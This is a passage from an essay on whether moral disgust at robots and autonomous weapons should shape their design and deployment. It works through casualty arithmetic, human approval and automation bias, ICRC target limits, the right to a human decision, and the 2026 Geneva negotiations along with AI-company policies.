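There is little direct evidence of this preference. Some of the Finnish care-home residents said that forced medication would be even more unnerving from a human nurse, because a human would be violating the patient's autonomy knowingly and deliberately. Laakasuo and colleagues don't say how many residents felt this way, and the residents were worried about deliberate force, which is not the same as cruelty.

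In the main experiments, people judged the use of force less harshly from a human nurse than from a robot, but nothing in the story suggested that the human nurse was cruel. A supplementary experiment with 403 participants included a human nurse whom her colleagues disliked. Participants approved of her more when she forced the patient to take the medicine than when she refused to. However, they had read only that she had a bad reputation, was sometimes late and didn't like working overtime, which gave them little reason to fear being alone with her.

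Research on hiring and consumer choices suggests that people are less likely to suspect machines than humans of prejudice or ulterior motives. It would be more useful to ask people who have been in prison or compulsory psychiatric care whether they would prefer a robot or human staff, and to tell some of them that the staff had a record of humiliating patients. Many might choose the robot, but others might ask who controls it. In San Francisco, people who distrusted the police expected armed robots to make the police more dangerous, and a patient could reasonably expect the same of a robot operated by nurses who had mocked him.

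## What the reaction should change in design and deployment

Armies, courts and hospitals have to decide how much weight to give moral disgust at the machines they are buying, although no one has settled whether it is justified. They can treat it as a warning, a harm to the people who feel it, a democratic preference or a veto. Each choice depends on a different assumption about how rational the reaction is.

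Disgust at a robot should be treated as a warning to look harder before going ahead. If nurses recoil from a robot that holds patients down, the hospital's managers should ask what bothers them, who can stop the robot, and what happens when it grips the wrong person. Even someone who thinks the reaction is mostly a by-product of human psychology can treat it as a warning, because a week of questions does little harm compared with a dangerous robot on every ward. But if an honest inquiry finds nothing wrong, the same feeling does not justify a second inquiry.

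A hospital can count people's distress at a robot as a harm without assuming that their moral disgust is right. A patient who panics when a robot approaches his bed suffers whether or not his panic makes sense. The hospital can weigh his distress against the robot's benefits or try to reassure him, though reassurance would be an odd response if he had noticed a real wrong. It is less clear whose distress should count. Interracial marriage once distressed many people, but couples owed them nothing for it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed disregarding preferences about how other people live. Under his proposal, the hospital would count the patient's panic but not the unease of a stranger who reads about the robot in a newspaper.

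The stranger may still have a say as a voter. Citizens can decide what institutions do in their name without proving that their preference is morally right, just as they can choose a park over a car park. But the preference should be informed. If most citizens oppose machine judges because they believe the machines take bribes, the government should correct that belief before acting on their preference. Voting is best suited to questions of punishment, because courts condemn people in the public's name and the voters live under the same courts. It is less suited to questions of war, because most of the people who would die as a result live abroad and can't vote.

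A veto forbids the machine whatever its benefits. António Guterres's demand for a ban on autonomous weapons comes close to this. A veto is justified only if the reaction responds to a real wrong and nothing can outweigh that wrong. An argument that vindicates the reaction establishes only the first condition. Purves and colleagues, for example, think a machine that kills does not act for the right reasons, but they would accept its use if it saved enough lives.

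### Four extra deaths

Suppose an air force's human crews cause 10 wrongful deaths in every 1,000 strikes, and an autonomous weapon would cause 6. Keeping the crews then means four more wrongful deaths per 1,000 strikes. Anyone who would keep them must think the way the machine decides is bad enough to outweigh those four deaths.

How bad that is depends on whom the machine wrongs. Sparrow's argument implies that it wrongs everyone it attacks, including lawful targets, so the wrong occurs in all 1,000 strikes. Let *w* be the weight of this wrong in each strike, where one wrongful death weighs 1. The machine's total is 6 + 1,000*w*, against 10 for the crews, so the crews are better if *w* is greater than 0.004, or 1/250 of a wrongful death. If each strike kills three people, as in the desert case, the threshold is 1/750 of a wrongful death for each person killed.

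Many people with a mild objection to killing by machine would accept a figure that small. But the sum assumes that small wrongs to many people can together outweigh a death, and some philosophers deny this. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician, Jones, trapped under equipment in a television station and getting painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now would interrupt a World Cup match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones however many viewers there are, because no single viewer loses anything comparable to what he suffers. If the same holds for strikes, 3,000 small failures of respect can't outweigh four lives. To outweigh them, the wrong to a single soldier would have to be comparable to a wrongful death, which is hard to believe when the crews would have killed him anyway.

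The manner of deciding might instead matter only when the machine kills someone it shouldn't have. If each such death counts as 1 + *x* wrongful deaths by human crews, the crews are better only if 6(1 + *x*) is more than 10, so *x* must be greater than two-thirds. Someone who keeps the crews for this reason has to think that three wrongful deaths by machine are worse than five by human crews.

All this assumes that the machine's figure of 6 is accurate. Suppose there is some chance that the weapon will do much worse in a real war than in trials, and cause 20 wrongful deaths per 1,000 strikes. The table shows how that chance changes the answer.

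| Chance that the true figure is 20 | Expected wrongful deaths per 1,000 strikes | Weight per strike needed to favour the crews | How much worse each wrongful death by machine must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 1/250 | 67% |
| 10% | 7.4 | 1/385 | 35% |
| 20% | 8.8 | 1/833 | 14% |
| 30% | 10.2 | none | none |

Above a chance of about 29%, the crews are better even for someone who doesn't care how the decision is made. Below that, a person with some doubt about the figure and some concern about how the decision is made can still reasonably prefer the crews, because the two reasons add up.

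How much doubt is reasonable depends partly on how many strikes the trials included. If six wrongful deaths occurred in 1,000 trial strikes, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 2 to 13 deaths per 1,000 strikes, so the machine could be worse than the crews, whose rate is 10. With 60 deaths in 10,000 strikes, the interval runs from about 4.6 to 7.7. These intervals treat each death as an independent event and allow only for luck in the sample, not for an enemy who learns to disguise trucks as ambulances or a flaw shared by every copy of the software. The crews' figure is also uncertain. Armies have reasons to undercount the civilians they kill, and if the true human figure is 15, the case for the machine is much stronger.

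### Human approval

Most designs that respond to the reaction keep the machine and add a person. The machine can be limited to giving advice, as most of Bigman and Gray's participants preferred, or it can propose an action that a person has to approve. Either arrangement works only if the person has enough information, time and authority to say no.

Time to review each decision is often the first thing lost. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* relays a Washington Post report that the US military used a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. A single officer reviewing all of them without sleeping would have had about 86 seconds for each. Twenty officers would have had nearly half an hour per target, which might be enough for a radar station but not for a house where several families live.

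People with enough time may still trust the machine too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to flag, and they did worse on the monitoring task than people without it. They also followed its recommendations when these contradicted both their training and instruments they knew were accurate.

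The result casts doubt on whether human approval makes a good machine safer. The better the machine, the less often the analyst finds a mistake, and the less reason she has to keep looking. An army could test her by adding known errors, such as a school, to the target list and blocking any strike on them later. If she approves the school, the army knows that its machine is in effect deciding alone. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by showing them images of weapons that aren't in the bags.

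When such a machine makes a mistake, the analyst may take the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that a human operator can similarly protect an automated system by absorbing the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over the system.

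In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since police concluded that she had been streaming a television programme. But the software had failed to recognise a pedestrian in time, and Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking. The company had also given her the job of monitoring a machine that nearly always worked, which people do badly.

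A moral crumple zone can calm angry people by giving them someone to blame, without giving them what they wanted. The families of people killed in a strike want whoever decided on it to answer for it, and the analyst didn't really decide. Approval can also soothe concern about respect without addressing it, because nobody can consider the person who will die when they have only 86 seconds and a button to press. Approval is probably the easiest way to quieten public opposition, and an army that wants to keep using the machine has a strong incentive to do nothing more.

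### Limits on targets and places

An army can also have people make the difficult judgments before the launch, by restricting what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed detailed restrictions. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that a commander who launches such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit. She must therefore judge in advance whether every strike it could make, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. She can do this only if there are few possibilities to consider.

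The ICRC wants a treaty to ban all autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects nobody can adequately predict or explain. Armies could use the rest only where there are no civilians, for a limited time and in a limited area, and with someone supervising who can switch them off. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) adds that the targets should be military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and radars. A civilian bus that carries troops may be a lawful target while they are on board, but it could be back on its normal route by the time the weapon strikes.

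These rules would probably allow the desert strike, as long as somebody was supervising the weapon. An artillery vehicle is military by nature, there are no civilians nearby, and the weapon recognises the vehicle rather than the men inside. The rules would therefore not satisfy people who find that strike abhorrent. They would, however, forbid using a machine to hunt insurgents in a town. The argument about respect led to a similar distinction, although the ICRC reaches it mainly by asking what a commander can foresee.

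The rules also leave a gap. One of the ICRC's reasons for banning weapons that target people is that those people may be wounded or trying to surrender, but the same is true of the crews of tanks and warships.

### A right to ask for a human

Courts, hospitals and shops can offer a human decision on request, which an army can't offer the enemy. This costs less than having people decide every case, and people who prefer a machine's decision can still have one. European data-protection law already gives people a limited version of this right.

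The right to ask for a human is worth little if people are deterred from using it. If a program can release a prisoner today but a human hearing takes three weeks, few prisoners will ask for the hearing. Patients may be afraid to annoy the staff by asking for a nurse. The human who takes over must also be able to change the outcome, or the request only creates another moral crumple zone. And if patients can ask for a nurse instead of the robot, a patient whom nurses have humiliated should arguably be able to ask for the robot.

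California went further for employees in 2026, when it banned employers from leaving the decision to fire someone to AI alone. Losing a job is less serious than prison or death, but the rule is relevant because it doesn't lapse when the software becomes more accurate. It therefore works as a rule of principle, even if some of its supporters were mainly worried about errors. It has the same weakness as relying on the analyst, since a manager can approve a list of dismissals as quickly as an analyst can approve a list of targets.

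### Making machines easier to accept

Designers might try to change the reaction instead of the decision, most simply by removing features that provoke it for no good reason. People judge a robot's moral choices more harshly when it looks eerily human, so a hospital could buy a robot that looks like a machine. This seems harmless, since without a humanlike face to distract them, people can pay attention to what the robot does.

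Adding features is more suspect. If a robot forces medicine on a patient, then lowers its eyes and says softly that it is sorry, the patient may calm down because he believes that it regrets hurting him. If it regrets nothing, its designers have deceived him about what he cared about. Bigman and Gray's emotional computer voice did little to make the machine more acceptable, but better imitations might work.

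Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's reasons. One way to detect it is to ask whether a design feature would reassure people just as well if the machine were bad. A sorrowful voice would, but a published record of injuries wouldn't. This test isn't enough on its own, because plain casing would also reassure people about a bad machine, yet it does so by removing a distraction, while the sorrowful voice supplies false evidence. Even a plain design can mislead, though. An armed police robot that looked like a floor cleaner would frighten fewer people by hiding what it could do to them.

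Gradual exposure can be honest or manipulative too. An honest hospital might let patients watch the robot at work, tell them how often it has hurt someone, and allow them to refuse it. A nervous patient who needs the robot to get out of bed might ask for help getting used to it. A city would be manipulating its residents if it bought unarmed robot dogs with a plan to arm them once people stopped noticing them, because it would be using familiarity to get around an objection it expected. A good sign of manipulation is that the plan would fail if the city published it.

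If Sparrow is right that the insult in killing by robot depends on convention, a manufacturer that reduces the public's revulsion is also changing the convention, which it has no right to do on the public's behalf. Revulsion can also warn of a problem, and a hospital that calms its nurses before asking what disturbed them may never find out that the robot grips too hard.

### What governments and companies have agreed to

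Governments came close to negotiating rules for autonomous weapons in 2026, then drew back. They were meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September, a group of government experts adopted a report with elements for a possible agreement, and a review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November to decide what to do next.

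*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the conference ended. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By about two o'clock on the morning of 21 November, the draft proposed only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, both were gone from the draft, and the states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

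A News reports that the experts will work on this instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be legally binding. A month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had supported a call for negotiations, but the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block the majority in Geneva.

ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding agreement. Opponents tend to say that the existing law of war is enough. Turkey told the expert group in September, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. It added that references to human control should not be read as requiring constant direct control of a weapon. This argument is about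 who may bind states and doesn't depend on how accurate the weapons are or whether they wrong anyone.

The changes that the United States and Russia obtained in September fit this pattern. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by IANS, the changes removed a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethical considerations, and a requirement that people review targets identified by AI before an attack. The reliability requirement would have mattered to someone who cares only about wrongful deaths, and the ethics provision to someone who objects on principle. If armies have no duty to show that a weapon is reliable, other governments also have less reason to believe an army that claims a figure of 6 against its crews' 10. The final report still says that complying with international law requires human judgement and control.

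The Red Cross argues from both principle and practical risk. After the conference it repeated its demand that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The demand sounds absolute, but the Red Cross's own proposals would let a machine choose which tank crew to kill, unless one says that the commander who set the limits had already made the decision. Its reasons in the ICRC working paper are mostly about reliability and misuse. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which weapons that target people wouldn't risk breaking the law, and it fears that police forces or criminals would get hold of them. A machine that reliably recognised surrender would weaken the first reason but not the second. The ICRC position paper leaves ethical concerns and the Martens Clause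 outside its scope, but insists that states must address the ethical concerns too.

Campaigners also combine the two. Before the conference, three organisations warned of indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), and one of their directors raised human dignity as a further concern. This makes political sense, because people who disagree about dignity can still agree that schools should not be bombed. But if the weapons improve, most of these dangers would shrink and campaigners would have to rely on dignity alone.

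Delay may also favour the opponents of a treaty because governments will find autonomous weapons harder to give up if they become ordinary while experts are still drafting. The ICRC points out that states banned blinding lasers before armies had widely used them, which spared people the kind of injuries that persuaded states to ban anti-personnel mines.

AI companies have set limits of their own. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. He said current models weren't reliable enough, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. His objection therefore depends on outcomes, and it did not rule out using the company's chatbot to help identify targets in Iran.

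OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which it announced soon afterwards, bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. The government's rules therefore determine what the limit covers. The main one, a 2023 directive that calls for appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, was under revision when IANS reported on it in September. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons was closer to a principle, but the company dropped it in 2025.
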